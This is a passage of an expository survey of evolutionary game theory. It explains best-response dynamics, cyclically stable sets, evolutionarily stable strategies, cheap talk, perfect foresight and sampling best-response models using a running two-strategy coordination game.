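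People can even stop using equilibrium strategies altogether. *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* (2009) shows this for correlated equilibrium, a broader notion than Nash equilibrium that lets players base their choices on a shared signal, such as a traffic light. The example has four strategies, and only the fourth is used in correlated equilibrium. If the fourth is not a best response at the start, it dies out and people cycle through the other three forever. The same happens in all games with sufficiently similar payoffs. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) proves a related result for a game with seven strategies, in which best-response play can end in a cycle among three of them.

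Both proofs use an "improvement principle" that also explains the order of moves in the three-strategy game. As a population moves towards a strategy b, everyone meets more and more b-players. A strategy that initially does worse than b can therefore overtake it only if it does better than b against b. Only R does better than L against L, only C does better than R against R, and only L does better than C against C. So people who are choosing L can switch only to R, then from R only to C, and from C only back to L.

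One objection is that the players in these examples are too naive. Somebody who revises just before the second corner chooses R, which is still the best response, even though C will overtake it almost immediately and stay ahead for more than a unit of time. The triangle has the same corners on every lap, so people would have many chances to notice the pattern and choose C early. If enough of them did, the cycle would change. The criticism of Nash equilibrium therefore depends on the assumption that people never learn to anticipate, which is easier to accept for a population that moves once towards all-A than for one that cycles for years.

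A defender of Nash equilibrium can also point out that any single state a population settles on must be an equilibrium, as the proof above shows. Best-response play also approaches equilibrium in large classes of games, including potential games and zero-sum games. But Gilboa and Matsui have shown that we cannot assume this in a game we know nothing else about. The dispute makes little difference for the running game, since each of its two cyclically stable sets consists of a single strict equilibrium.

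### Dominated and duplicate strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy earns more whatever the other players do. People who choose best responses never adopt such a strategy, even if they misjudge the state. Gilboa and Matsui report that removing strictly dominated strategies one after another does not affect the cyclically stable sets. Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium lacks this property because it allows players to choose a dominated strategy by mistake, and the others have to take that possibility into account.

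A dominated strategy can still affect where a particular population ends up. Suppose we add a strategy D to the running game that earns 1 against everyone, and that A earns 2 against a D-player and B earns 10. A always earns more than D, so all-A and all-B are still the only socially stable strategies. But in a population where 50 percent play A, 20 percent play B and 30 percent play D, B earns 3.8 and A only 2.5, so people move to B and the population approaches all-B. Without the D-players, 71 percent of the initial population would have played A, and the population would have approached all-A.

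Weakly dominated strategies, which never earn more than some alternative but sometimes earn the same, can survive. A person who never meets the opponents against whom such a strategy does worse has no reason to avoid it and may not know about the difference.

Adding a duplicate strategy makes no real difference. If we add a second version of B with identical payoffs, people at all-B can drift between the two versions, so the single state becomes a set of states that differ only in how many people use each version, and everyone still earns 4. But Myerson's proper equilibrium, another refinement, is sensitive to such redundant strategies.

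Small changes in payoffs can change the cyclically stable sets abruptly. As the payoff of B against A rises from 0, all-A stays socially stable as long as that payoff is below 3. At exactly 3, people at all-A are indifferent between A and B. Once a few of them drift to B, B is the better choice, and the population moves to all-B. An analyst who knows the payoffs only approximately may therefore misjudge such borderline cases.

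### Evolutionarily stable strategies and satisfied newcomers

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973 as a notion of stability for biological populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if any small group of mutants playing a different strategy does worse than the rest of the population. More precisely, a mutant strategy must earn less against the established strategy than the established strategy earns against itself. If the two earn the same, the established strategy must do better against the mutants than the mutants do against one another.

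In the running game, A and B both pass this test, but the mixed equilibrium fails. Mutants who always play A earn 2.4 against the mixed population, the same as everyone else, so the second condition applies. The mixture fails this condition because it earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 against the mutants, while the mutants earn 3 against one another.

This test doesn't involve any learning process, but its results carry over to best-response dynamics. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, proves that if every available choice has a positive share in an evolutionarily stable strategy, a population reaches that strategy from every starting point in finite time. He does this, as Harris does for zero-sum games, by tracking how much people could still gain by switching to a best response. If some choices are absent from the evolutionarily stable strategy, the result holds for populations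 that start close enough to it. Sandholm, in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, proves that regular evolutionarily stable strategies are stable in this local sense under best-response dynamics and several other families of learning rules.

A state with this property is also socially stable. Over any limited period, a path with tiny errors stays close to some error-free path, which leads back to the stable state. So a population that starts at the stable state can never get far from it.

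Suppose pairs of people earn 1 if they take different roads and 0 if they take the same one. If 80 percent take the left road, everyone who revises chooses the right one, and the population is evenly split after 0.47 units of time. The even split is evolutionarily stable, and therefore socially stable, although it is not a strict equilibrium. This result depends on who meets whom, as Gilboa and Matsui emphasise. If each pair consisted of one buyer and one seller, a slight excess of buyers on the left road would send sellers to the right, which would bring more buyers to the left. The two groups would end up on different roads, so the even split would no longer be socially stable.

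Social stability is a weaker requirement than evolutionary stability. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a population that plays the three choices equally often is not evolutionarily stable, because mutants who always play rock do as well as everyone else, both against the population and against one another. But the even mixture is socially stable, because Hofbauer's convergence theorem covers all symmetric zero-sum games, including this one.

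Maynard Smith and Price's test also allows for some mutants who would have no reason to keep their strategy. Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, objects that a strategy that upsets the established one may itself be very unstable. He considers only mutants who are satisfied with their strategy once they have entered, and looks for sets of Nash equilibria that the population cannot be moved out of by small groups of such mutants.

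When everyone plays B in the running game, newcomers who play A must make up 40 percent of the population before A earns them at least as much as B. At the mixed equilibrium, 1 percent is enough, because their entry raises the share of A-players to 40.6 percent, at which A earns 2.406 and B earns 2.376.

When a small group of Swinkels's newcomers enters, the population moves in a straight line towards their strategy, which is a best response to the state at the end of the line. Every point on the line is close to that state, so the move is an ε-accessible path with an error no larger than roughly the size of the group. If ever smaller groups of satisfied newcomers, entering one after another, can take a population to some distant state, that state is accessible.

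Matsui returned to the concept in *Best response dynamics and socially stable strategies* (1992), which deals with evolutionarily stable strategies, forward induction and preplay communication (players exchanging messages before they choose). The terminology has changed slightly over the years. In 1991 the main concept was the cyclically stable set, and "socially stable strategy" meant the special case of a single state. The 1992 title refers to socially stable strategies instead and uses the name "best response dynamics" for the process. By 2019 Matsui was using another term for the set, and noted that he and Gilboa had called it a cyclically stable set.

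### Forward induction without clever players

Forward induction, or inferring a player's intentions from her earlier moves, usually relies on sophisticated reasoning. An extension of the running game shows that best-response dynamics can have the same effect.

Suppose every pair consists of an owner and a partner. The owner can either play the running game with the partner or decline and take a sure 3.5, in which case the partner gets a fixed amount. An owner who plays A in the game can earn at most 3, so an owner who gives up 3.5 must be planning to play B. A partner who reasons this way will also play B, and both will earn 4.

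Now consider a population in which nobody reasons this way. All owners decline, and 90 percent of partners would play A if anybody entered. This is an equilibrium, since an owner who entered with B would earn only 0.4 on average. But because the partners never get to play, they have no reason to prefer either strategy, and their intentions may drift. If the share who would play B rises above 87.5 percent, entering with B earns the owner more than 3.5. Owners then begin to enter, partners who meet them have a reason to choose B, and the population moves towards the state in which every owner enters and everybody plays B. That state is a strict equilibrium, so the population cannot drift back.

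Small errors matter when a few owners still enter with A. Their number shrinks as they revise but never reaches zero. Partners who observed the population exactly would see that the only owners who enter play A, and would keep choosing A forever. But once these owners are very rare, a partner who can misjudge the state slightly may believe that the few who enter play B, and the drift can begin. From every state the population can eventually reach the one in which all owners enter and everyone plays B, so this is the only socially stable strategy, and here it is the efficient outcome.

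Swinkels's sets give the same result for a different reason, which is that they withstand the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. Entering with A is worse than declining, so we can remove it. After that, A is never better than B for a partner and is worse whenever an owner enters, so we can remove A as well. The owner then enters, because entering gives 4 and declining gives 3.5. Swinkels also proves that his sets have the "never a weak best response" property. Roughly, they survive the removal of strategies that are not best responses to any equilibrium in the set. His companion paper, *Evolution and Strategic Stability* (1992), gives a simple evolutionary condition under which a set of strategy profiles contains a subset that is strategically stable in the sense Kohlberg and Mertens had proposed for highly rational players.

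The conclusion about owners and partners is limited, because accessibility means only that the drift could happen, and the definition doesn't specify how long it would take. Indifferent partners might drift towards A just as easily, or keep their old intentions. If everyone has declined for years and the population of partners has settled on A, a possible way out may not help much.

### Refinements that limit the drift

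Balkenborg and colleagues' refined process limits how far indifferent people can drift by allowing only strategies that are the unique best response in some nearby state. The effect is clearest in a game they analyse where each of two players chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble. The gamble also yields 1 if the other player takes the sure payoff, but if both gamble, both get nothing.

The gamble is weakly dominated. If some people on both sides gamble at the start, ordinary best responses move the population straight towards the state in which nobody gambles. But once all players on one side take the sure payoff, players on the other side are indifferent, so gambling can spread among them. The cyclically stable set therefore contains every state in which at least one side never gambles. Gambling is never the unique best response, so nobody takes it up under the refined process,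 and only the state without gambling remains stable.

The two approaches assume different kinds of error. Gilboa and Matsui's definition allows everybody to make the same error at the same time, so a whole population can drift in one direction. Balkenborg and colleagues describe people who hold many slightly different beliefs. If the beliefs are diverse enough, hardly anyone believes that the population is in exactly the state at which a dominated strategy ties, so hardly anyone chooses it. Diverse beliefs seem more realistic when people gather their own information, but if they all read the same inaccurate report, a common error seems more realistic.

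Other theorists have looked for stable sets of strategies instead of stable sets of states. Basu and Weibull call a set of strategies closed under rational behaviour if it contains every best response to every mixture of its members. Balkenborg and colleagues note that such sets are stable under best-response dynamics, which makes them easy to find without tracing any paths. However, they can be uninformative. In the three-strategy game, the smallest such set contains all three strategies, since each leads to the next, whereas the cyclically stable set is a single triangle with known corners. In matching pennies, the smallest closed set also contains every strategy, although only one state is socially stable.

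None of these refinements selects between the two pure equilibria of the running game. A and B are each closed under rational behaviour on their own. The refined process also has no drift to limit at all-A or all-B, because nobody is indifferent there. Once a population is at all-A, best responses with small errors will keep it there, even if everybody knows that all-B would give higher payoffs.

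## Costless messages and the efficient outcome

A population may be able to leave all-A if the two people in each pair exchange messages before they choose. The messages cost nothing, commit nobody to anything and have no meaning at the start. Economists call this cheap talk. One reason to expect little from it is that costless communication can never destroy a Nash equilibrium, as Kim and Sobel point out in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (1995). If everyone else ignores the messages and plays A, nobody gains by paying attention to them.

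But an equilibrium need not be stable. In *Cheap-talk and cooperation in a society*, Matsui (1991) studied two large populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose members meet at random, exchange messages and then play a game with two actions each. He assumed common interests, meaning that the game has only one Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. The running game meets this condition because only B against B gives either player 4. Matsui proved that the game with messages has only one cyclically stable set (a set that best responses with vanishing errors cannot leave), and that every pair in it reaches the efficient outcome. Without messages, this result can fail, as it does in the running game.

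### How a population leaves all-A

Suppose people can say "red" or "blue". A strategy consists of a word to say and an action to play after hearing each word. At first everyone says "red" and would play A after either word, so everyone earns 3. Since nobody says "blue", sellers who would answer it with B also earn 3. Their strategy is therefore also a best response, and their number can drift up or down without changing anyone's payoff.

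Let s be the share of sellers who would answer "blue" with B. A buyer who says "blue" earns 3 − s if she then plays A, and 4s if she then plays B.

| s | "red", then A | "blue", then A | "blue", then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

If all the sellers who revised happened to start answering "blue" with B, s would reach 75 percent after 1.39 units of time. The partners in the forward-induction example drifted in the same way while no owner entered. Once s rises above 75 percent, the buyers' only best response is to say "blue" and play B, and those who revise switch to it. The sellers who still answer "blue" with A earn 2 from these buyers but could earn 4 with B, so they change their reply. B spreads until nearly every pair plays it.

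If half the people say "red" and half say "blue" at the start, but all play A whatever they hear, the choice of word doesn't affect payoffs. The share of people using each word can therefore drift too, until one word falls out of use and the escape can begin.

Another, quicker route is what Arthur Robson named the secret handshake in 1990. A few buyers and sellers say "blue" and play B only if they hear "blue" in return. With everyone else they play A and earn 3 as before, but with one another they earn 4. If they make up a share z of each population, they earn 3 + z on average, so the practice can spread however small their initial share.

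The handshake can fail if the others punish an unfamiliar word, as in the populations that Banerjee and Weibull (2000) describe in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*. In the running game, the harshest punishment is an unpredictable reply. If 60 percent of people would answer "blue" with B and 40 percent with A, someone who says "blue" to them earns 2.4 whatever she plays. As long as nobody says "blue", being ready to punish it neither raises nor lowers anyone's payoff, so nothing stops people from drifting away from it.

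Once the population reaches the efficient outcome, it cannot leave. Everyone there earns 4, the highest payoff in the game, so a best response must also earn 4, which requires both members of each pair to play B. People can still change which word they say, or how they would reply to a word that nobody uses. If those replies drift to A, saying the unused word earns at most 3, so people avoid it. The population may therefore move among many states while everyone keeps playing B, which is why Matsui's theorem concerns a set of states.

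This argument requires common interests. *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?* (Schlag, 1994) gives an example in which one player always earns 1, while the other earns 1 or 0 depending on his own action. Suppose the second player's reply to an unused word drifts to the action that earns him 0. The first player loses nothing by using that word, so she may start to use it, and the players then leave the efficient outcome. For two populations under replicator dynamics, Schlag proves that a stable set exists only if the players have common interests, and that it then contains exactly the efficient states.

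### When every word is in use

In Matsui's model, buyers meet only sellers. In a single population where anyone can meet anyone, messages may not be enough to reach the efficient outcome. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes a state in which people use every word and still earn less than the efficient payoff. In the running game with two words, half the people say "red" and half say "blue". Two people play A if they said the same word and B if they didn't. Everyone earns 3.5 on average.

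Nobody can earn more by changing strategy alone. A person who plays B after hearing her own word earns 0 instead of 3. No reply can drift without lowering the person's payoff, because everyone hears each word half the time. The words also return to an even split. If 51 percent say "red", they earn 3.49 and the others earn 3.51, so people move back to "blue". The state is evolutionarily stable and therefore socially stable.

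More words reduce the loss, since two people who meet are then less likely to use the same word. Banerjee and Weibull's formula gives an average of 4 − 1/n for n words in the running game, or 3.9 with ten. With three actions, however, the average may stay far below the best payoff even with many words. Suppose two people each earn 10, 4 or 3 when they both choose the first, second or third action, and nothing when they choose different actions. If they choose the action worth 4 after different words and the one worth 3 after the same word, the average stays below 4 however many words there are. Schlag shows that this too is an evolutionarily stable state.

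With separate populations, the two-word state in the running game is unstable. If slightly more than half the buyers say "red", sellers do better by saying "blue", which makes "red" better for buyers. Eventually all buyers say one word, all sellers say the other, and every pair plays B. Two words are enough for Matsui's result, but Schlag argues that the result depends as much on the division into two populations as on communication. Hurkens and Schlag (1999) later found in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models* that within one population, messages ensure efficiency in games like this one only if players can commit while communicating.

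Separate populations do not always prevent this deadlock in larger games. Matsui's result extends to pure coordination games with any finite number of actions, where both players always earn the same, but Kim and Sobel point out that it does not extend to every game with common interests. One of their earlier examples, which Schlag analyses, has three equilibria. The first gives both players 10, the second gives the buyer 2 and the seller 1, and the third gives the buyer 1 and the seller 2. Suppose pairs play the second equilibrium when their words differ and the third when their words match. Buyers then want the words to differ and sellers want them to match, so they "waste their words over arguing which inefficient equilibrium to play".

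The choice of words here has the same structure as matching pennies. Under best-response dynamics, both populations spiral towards an even split, where each side earns 1.5 on average. Every word is in use there, so they have no unused word with which to reach the payoff of 10. Under replicator dynamics, they circle around the even split, and Schlag shows that a suitable sequence of small disturbances can lead them to a state with an unused word and from there to the efficient outcome.

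### Kim and Sobel's random process

Kim and Sobel avoid such deadlocks by choosing at random who revises. Their model has a finite number of people in each of two roles. In every round, each person plays once against everyone in the other role, and then at most one person changes strategy. A person with the lowest payoff in her role always has some chance of being chosen, and she may then adopt any strategy that does at least as well as her old one against the current population, but never a worse one. Revisions continue even when everyone earns the same, so replies to unused words can drift.

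A stable set in this model is a minimal set of states that the process cannot leave. Kim and Sobel prove that if the players have common interests and at least two words, there is exactly one stable set, which consists of all the states in which everyone earns the efficient payoff. The population reaches it with probability one from any starting point. A deadlock over words eventually ends because, by chance, everyone in one role may revise one after another while nobody in the other role does. They can then all adopt the same best response, which leaves a word unused. The result also holds if people adopt only best responses.

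In a single population, Kim and Sobel's argument requires at least two words per person, so that unused words are always available, and everyone must have some chance to revise in each round. A village of 100 would need at least 200 words, which is easy for a natural language but much harder for a population that signals with a few badges or colours.

When interests conflict, the process predicts very little. Kim and Sobel consider a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone cheats. People in the second role may drift towards cooperating when they hear an unused word. People in the first role then start to say that word, still cheat, and earn the highest payoff in the game. Their victims go back to cheating when they revise their strategies, and later people in the second role may exploit those in the first. There is still only one stable set, but it contains a state for every efficient payoff,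 including those in which one side exploits the other.

Kim and Sobel accept that their assumption about drift is too generous here, because even people of limited rationality should not plan to cooperate when cheating always gives a higher payoff. The objection is weaker in the running example, where B is the best reply to B.

### How long the drift could take

Kim and Sobel acknowledge that a population could remain at an inefficient outcome for a long time. Suppose each seller chooses her reply to the unused word by tossing a coin. The chance that more than 75 percent of sellers would answer with B at a given moment is about 0.6 percent with 20 sellers, but about one in 11 million with 100. In a very large population, independent choices would keep the share near one half almost indefinitely. To leave the inefficient outcome, a large population therefore needs something that pushes many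 people in the same direction, such as a shared rumour or a common misperception.

A modest amount of drift can even delay the escape. If half the population would answer "blue" with B, people who use the secret handshake earn only 2.5 from everyone else, so they must make up more than a third of the population to earn more than 3. A tiny group is enough when everyone else answers with A.

Drift may also lower payoffs. Suppose 1 percent of buyers say "blue" by accident and then play A out of habit. A seller who answers "blue" with B earns 0 instead of 3 from these buyers, an average loss of 0.03. As in the forward-induction example, the drift then continues only if sellers slightly misjudge play. Banerjee and Weibull consider the medium run more relevant for many economic applications, and their stability test ignores slow drift. With two words, populations with average payoffs of 3, 3.5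 and 4 in the running game can meet the test, including one in which everybody plays A and earns 3.

The number of words can matter for another reason. Vyrastekova (2002), in *Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk*, studies a single large population whose members copy whoever earned most in the last period and occasionally choose at random by mistake. Some people say random words and always play the same action. Others have a favourite word and play the efficient action, B, only when they hear it. With more words, people who always play A are less likely to say someone's favourite word by chance and mislead her into playing B. In the running game, the efficient outcome prevails in the long run if there are more than (2 − 0)/(4 − 3) = 2 words, so three are enough.

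### Messages that people have a reason to believe

So far the words have had no meaning of their own. If people instead say "A" or "B" to announce what they intend to play, they have a reason to tell the truth in the running game. Someone who intends to play A earns 3 if her partner plays A and 2 if her partner plays B, so she wants her partner to expect A. Likewise, someone who intends to play B wants her partner to expect B. A game with this property is self-signalling, and the message "B" is credible in it.

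If the payoff to A against B rises from 2 to 3.5, all-B is still the efficient equilibrium, but a player who intends to play A now earns more when her partner plays B. She will therefore say "B" whatever she intends to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a similar example that an agreement to play the efficient equilibrium may carry no information, because even a player who plans to break it would want to make it.

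*An Evolutionary Analysis of Pre-Play Communication and Efficiency in Games* (Amaya, 2004) assumes that people can change their words faster than their actions, which makes this condition decisive. A manufacturer, for example, can tell its partners something new tomorrow but needs years to build a factory. Suppose everyone has the equipment for A only, and a few newcomers arrive who can play either action and try the secret handshake. In the running example, the established firms have no reason to copy the newcomers' word, because a newcomer who answers with B would leave them with 2 instead of 3. The newcomers can therefore recognise one another, earn more than the rest and spread.

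With 3.5 instead of 2, the established firms copy the word at once, hoping a newcomer will play B. Newcomers who hear the word then almost always face a firm that can only play A, so they stop answering with B and earn no more than anyone else. Amaya finds that only the efficient outcome is stable when the game is self-signalling, and that both outcomes are stable when it is not. This result does not depend on risk dominance. If the payoff of B against B rose from 4 to 50, all-B would become risk-dominant, but a player who intended to play A would still have the same reason to say "B".

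Matsui's theorem covers both versions of the game. In the version with 3.5, the slow drift in replies no longer works, because as soon as a few sellers would answer "blue" with B, buyers do best to say "blue" and play A. The handshake still works, because someone who uses it earns 4 from another user, while a cheat earns 3.5. Anyone who is free to choose both word and action therefore prefers to use it. Amaya's established firms would also gain by using it, but they lack the equipment to play B.

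Amaya's result has two weaknesses. First, the flexible newcomers in the second version earn as much as everyone else, so they may accumulate until the handshake becomes worthwhile. Amaya fixes this by adding a tiny cost of keeping both kinds of equipment. Second, the claim that fully flexible people must end at the efficient outcome relies on Matsui's theorem, but Amaya's players belong to a single population, where Schlag's state with an average payoff of 3.5 is also stable.

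The outcome also depends on whether signals or actions change faster. If the signal is a physical trait that changes slowly while actions change quickly, the established population cannot copy the newcomers' signal in time. Amaya argues informally that the handshake then succeeds whether or not the game is self-signalling.

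## Players who look ahead or observe only a small sample

Without messages, all-A and all-B are both stable under best-response dynamics. This assumes that people who revise their actions respond only to current play and observe it almost exactly. If they look ahead or observe only two other people, all-B can become unstable while all-A remains stable, even though nobody makes random mistakes.

### Foresight when choices are hard to reverse

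A firm that buys equipment for one technical standard cares which standard others will use over the next few years, not just today. *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (Matsui and Matsuyama, 1995) models such decisions. As before, people in a large population meet in random pairs, but they can change strategy only at random times. A person who revises therefore compares expected payoffs over the whole period until her next chance, giving later payoffs less weight. She correctly forecasts how the population will move. A path is called a perfect foresight path if everyone who revises along it makes the best choice given the rest of the path.

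Let one unit of time again be the average wait between revisions, and let θ be the discount rate per unit. A player weights a payoff t units ahead in proportion to e^(−(1+θ)t), because the chance of still having the same commitment is e^(−t) and the discount factor is e^(−θt). In the running game, A earns 2 + x and B earns 4 − 4x at each moment, so A is better if the weighted average of the future share of A-players is above 0.4, the critical mass.

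Suppose the population is at all-B and people expect everyone who revises from now on to choose A. The share of A-players will then follow 1 − e^(−t), and its weighted average is

(1 + θ) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(1+θ)t) (1 − e^(−t)) dt = 1/(2 + θ).

A is the better choice if θ is below 0.5, because 5/(2 + θ) is then greater than 2. People who revise later will face even more A-players and so have a stronger reason to choose A, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling. If θ is 0.1, for example, the first people to revise face a weighted average of 48 percent A-players, and they earn about 2.48 from A, compared with 2.10 from B.

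Now suppose everyone plays A but expects everyone else to switch to B. Under that expectation, the share of A-players falls as e^(−t), and its weighted average is (1 + θ)/(2 + θ), which is at least one half for any θ ≥ 0. B is the better choice only if this average is below 0.4. The share of A-players cannot fall faster than e^(−t), so no expectation about the others can make B the better choice.

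Someone who hardly discounts the future and revises at the start of a complete switch from B to A will meet, on average, about as many A-players as B-players before she can revise again. These are the same even odds that define risk dominance. For any critical mass q*, the population can leave all-B if θ is below 1/q* − 2, which is positive only if q* is below one half.

Matsui and Matsuyama prove the general result for games with two strategies per player. They call an equilibrium absorbing if every perfect foresight path that starts close enough to it leads to it, and globally accessible if at least one such path leads to it from every starting point. With small enough friction, a strict equilibrium is both globally accessible and the only absorbing state if and only if it is risk-dominant.

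Friction here means the discount rate multiplied by the average length of a commitment. For someone who discounts at 5 percent a year, friction reaches 0.5 only if commitments last ten years on average, and it is about 0.004 if they last a month. By this measure, friction is small for most everyday choices.

Foresight does not lead players to the efficient outcome. Players who leave all-B know that they are moving from a state where everyone earns 4 to one where everyone earns 3, but they would do even worse by keeping B while the others switch.

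### When more than one expectation can fulfil itself

Staying at all-B is also a perfect foresight path, because B is the best choice if everyone expects the population to stay there. The next table shows the starting shares of A-players from which an expected switch to all-A or all-B can be self-fulfilling. The last column is for a model with small random changes in payoffs, described below.

| Discount rate θ | Switch to all-A possible | Switch to all-B possible | Tipping point with small payoff shocks |
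|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | from any share | up to 76% | none, everyone chooses A |
| 1 | from 10% | up to 60% | 20% |
| 2 | from 20% | up to 53% | 30% |
| 10 | from 35% | up to 44% | 38% |

When θ is 0.1, a population with up to 76 percent A-players could move to all-A or all-B, depending on what people expect. All-A is safer than all-B only in that no change in expectations can move the population away from it. When θ is very large, people care only about the immediate future, the thresholds all approach 40 percent, and the model reduces to best-response dynamics.

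Perfect foresight also requires all players to have the same correct forecast. Matsui and Oyama (2002), in *Rationalizable Foresight Dynamics*, drop this requirement. Their players may disagree and may be wrong, as long as each can justify her forecast by assuming that the others choose best responses to forecasts they can justify in the same way. For the running game, the threshold remains θ = 0.5. Both all-A and all-B are stable when θ > 0.5, but only all-A is stable when 0 < θ ≤ 0.5.

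In other games the extra freedom makes predictions vaguer. In the earlier example of two roads, where people earn 1 by taking a different road from their partner, best-response dynamics lead to an even split. Under Matsui and Oyama's assumptions with θ = 1, the share on the left road can fluctuate anywhere between 27 and 73 percent. People who keep expecting a shift to the left road keep choosing the right one, which repeatedly makes their forecasts wrong.

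Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, get a single prediction by letting payoffs change at random. In their example, A earns a bonus that drifts up and down, and when the bonus is zero the payoffs are those of the running game. If the bonus is far enough above 2, A is the better choice whatever the others do. Someone who revises when the bonus is slightly lower knows that it may soon rise, and that others would then choose A while she is still committed, so she chooses A. That gives people a reason to choose A at a still lower bonus, and so on.

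A similar chain of reasoning in favour of B starts from very negative bonuses. As commitments become short, the two chains meet at a bonus of −0.5, where the critical mass is one half. At any higher bonus, everyone who revises chooses A, regardless of how many people currently play it. With a bonus of zero, a population in which everyone plays B therefore starts switching to A immediately.

If the payoff changes are tiny and the length of commitments stays fixed, the current state can still matter. Burdzy and colleagues' formula for this case implies that people in the running game choose A if its share is above 0.4 − 0.2/θ. This threshold is negative when θ is below 0.5, so they always choose A. For a larger θ there is a tipping point, shown in the table, that is always lower than the myopic model's 40 percent.

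Their argument requires that payoffs could change enough, even if only in the distant future, to make either strategy better regardless of what others do. That seems plausible for competing technologies but less so for the side of the road, because it is hard to imagine a change that would make driving on the left a good idea while everyone else drives on the right. Without such a possibility, the reasoning has no starting point, and expectations again determine the outcome.

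### Foresight in larger games

Myopic people can get stuck at all-B, the lower of the two peaks of the running game's potential, while people who look ahead can leave it for the higher peak. Hofbauer and Sorger prove that in all symmetric two-player potential games, when discount rates are small, the state with the highest potential is the only one that is both absorbing and globally accessible. *p-Dominance and Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics* (Oyama, 2002) shows the same for any equilibrium that is p-dominant for some p below one half.

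Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008), in *Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics*, combine both results for games with strategic complements. Such a game may not have a potential, but its best responses may be comparable to those of a game that has one. If so, the state with the highest potential in the comparison game is generally selected in the original game too. But they also find that in a three-player game where people earn something only if all three make the same choice, each of the two coordinated outcomes can be globally accessible, so foresight does not select between them.

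### Best responses to a small sample

In a population of a million, nobody can observe what everyone is doing. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, return to myopic players but let each person who revises observe only n randomly chosen people. She treats this sample as if it were the whole population and chooses the best response to it. If w(x) is the probability that she ends up choosing A when a share x of the population plays it, the share of A-players changes at the rate

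dx/dt = w(x) − x.

With a sample of one, people simply copy whoever they observe. Then w(x) = x, and the population stays where it is.

With a sample of two, someone who sees one A-player and one B-player chooses A, because all-A is risk-dominant. She chooses B only if both people in her sample play B, which has probability (1 − x)². So w(x) = 1 − (1 − x)², and

dx/dt = 1 − (1 − x)² − x = x(1 − x).

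This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so the population approaches all-A from any positive starting share of A-players. For example, if 10 percent play A, 19 percent of those who revise see at least one A-player and choose A, although B is the better choice. If 1 percent play A at the start, the share reaches 50 percent after about 4.6 units of time and 99 percent after about 9.2.

If everyone plays B, nobody can observe an A-player, so everyone keeps playing B. A very small group of A-players may also disappear by chance before anyone notices it. In a large population, a lone A-player has about an even chance of starting the switch to A, while ten A-players fail only about one time in a thousand. Oyama and colleagues cite Sandholm's earlier result that, in finite populations, the switch becomes nearly certain as the population grows if some fixed share plays A at the start.

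With a sample of three, one A-player is no longer enough. In such a sample A earns 2.33 and B earns 2.67, so people choose A only if they see at least two A-players. Now w(x) = 3x² − 2x³, and

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

With samples of three, the share of A-players rises when it is above one half and falls when it is below, so all-A and all-B are both stable. The efficient equilibrium, all-B, has a larger basin of attraction than it does when people observe the population exactly. For example, a population with 45 percent A-players now moves to all-B instead of all-A.

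| Sample size n | A-players needed in the sample | Share above which A spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | any positive share |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 23% |
| 6 | 3 | 35% |
| very large | 40% of the sample | 40% |

The threshold rises and falls as the sample grows because a player can only observe a whole number of people. The required 40 percent rounds up to two thirds in a sample of three and to one half in a sample of four. A larger sample therefore doesn't consistently favor either equilibrium.

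Oyama and colleagues give the general condition as 1/n-dominance, which means that a strategy is the unique best response whenever at least one person in n plays it. Someone who samples n people will then adopt the strategy after seeing just one of them play it, and it spreads from almost every starting point. In the running game, A is ½-dominant but not ⅓-dominant, so the condition holds for samples of two and fails for samples of three. Small samples can also favor the efficient equilibrium. If B earned 6 instead of 4 against B, the critical mass would be 57 percent, B would be ½-dominant, and samples of two would lead to all-B.

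Sampling can select an equilibrium even when no single strategy passes this test. Oyama and colleagues use a three-strategy game from Young, whose sampling model also includes mistakes.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 earns | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 earns | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 earns | 0 | 5 | 8 |

With samples of two, anyone who sees at least one person playing strategy 2 or 3 will choose one of those strategies, so strategy 1 dies out. Strategy 3 is the best response to an even split between the remaining two, so it takes over. The population reaches the efficient equilibrium, with a payoff of 8, whereas models based on rare mistakes select strategy 2.

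### Samples of different sizes

Only some people need to have small samples for a strategy to spread. Oyama and colleagues prove that a ½-dominant strategy spreads from any positive starting share if more than two thirds of people observe two others, even if everyone else observes thousands. A ¼-dominant strategy also spreads this way if 37 percent of people observe four others.

With fewer people relying on small samples, the population may not coordinate at all. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025) show in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* that if everyone has the same sample size, and it is larger than one, any mixed state is unstable. But in a game equivalent to the running game, a mixed state is stable if between 50 and 60 percent of the population observe two others and the rest observe very many.

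Suppose the first group makes up 55 percent, and everyone else observes the population exactly. As long as A's share is below 40 percent, only people in the first group choose A. The population is then at rest when

0.55 (2x − x²) = x,

which gives x = 2 − 1/0.55, or about 18 percent. If fewer people play A, the small samples still turn up enough A-players for the strategy to spread. If more do, the well-informed keep choosing B and the share falls back. A population that starts with a positive share below 40 percent ends up at 18 percent, and one that starts above 40 percent ends up at all-A. All-B is unstable.

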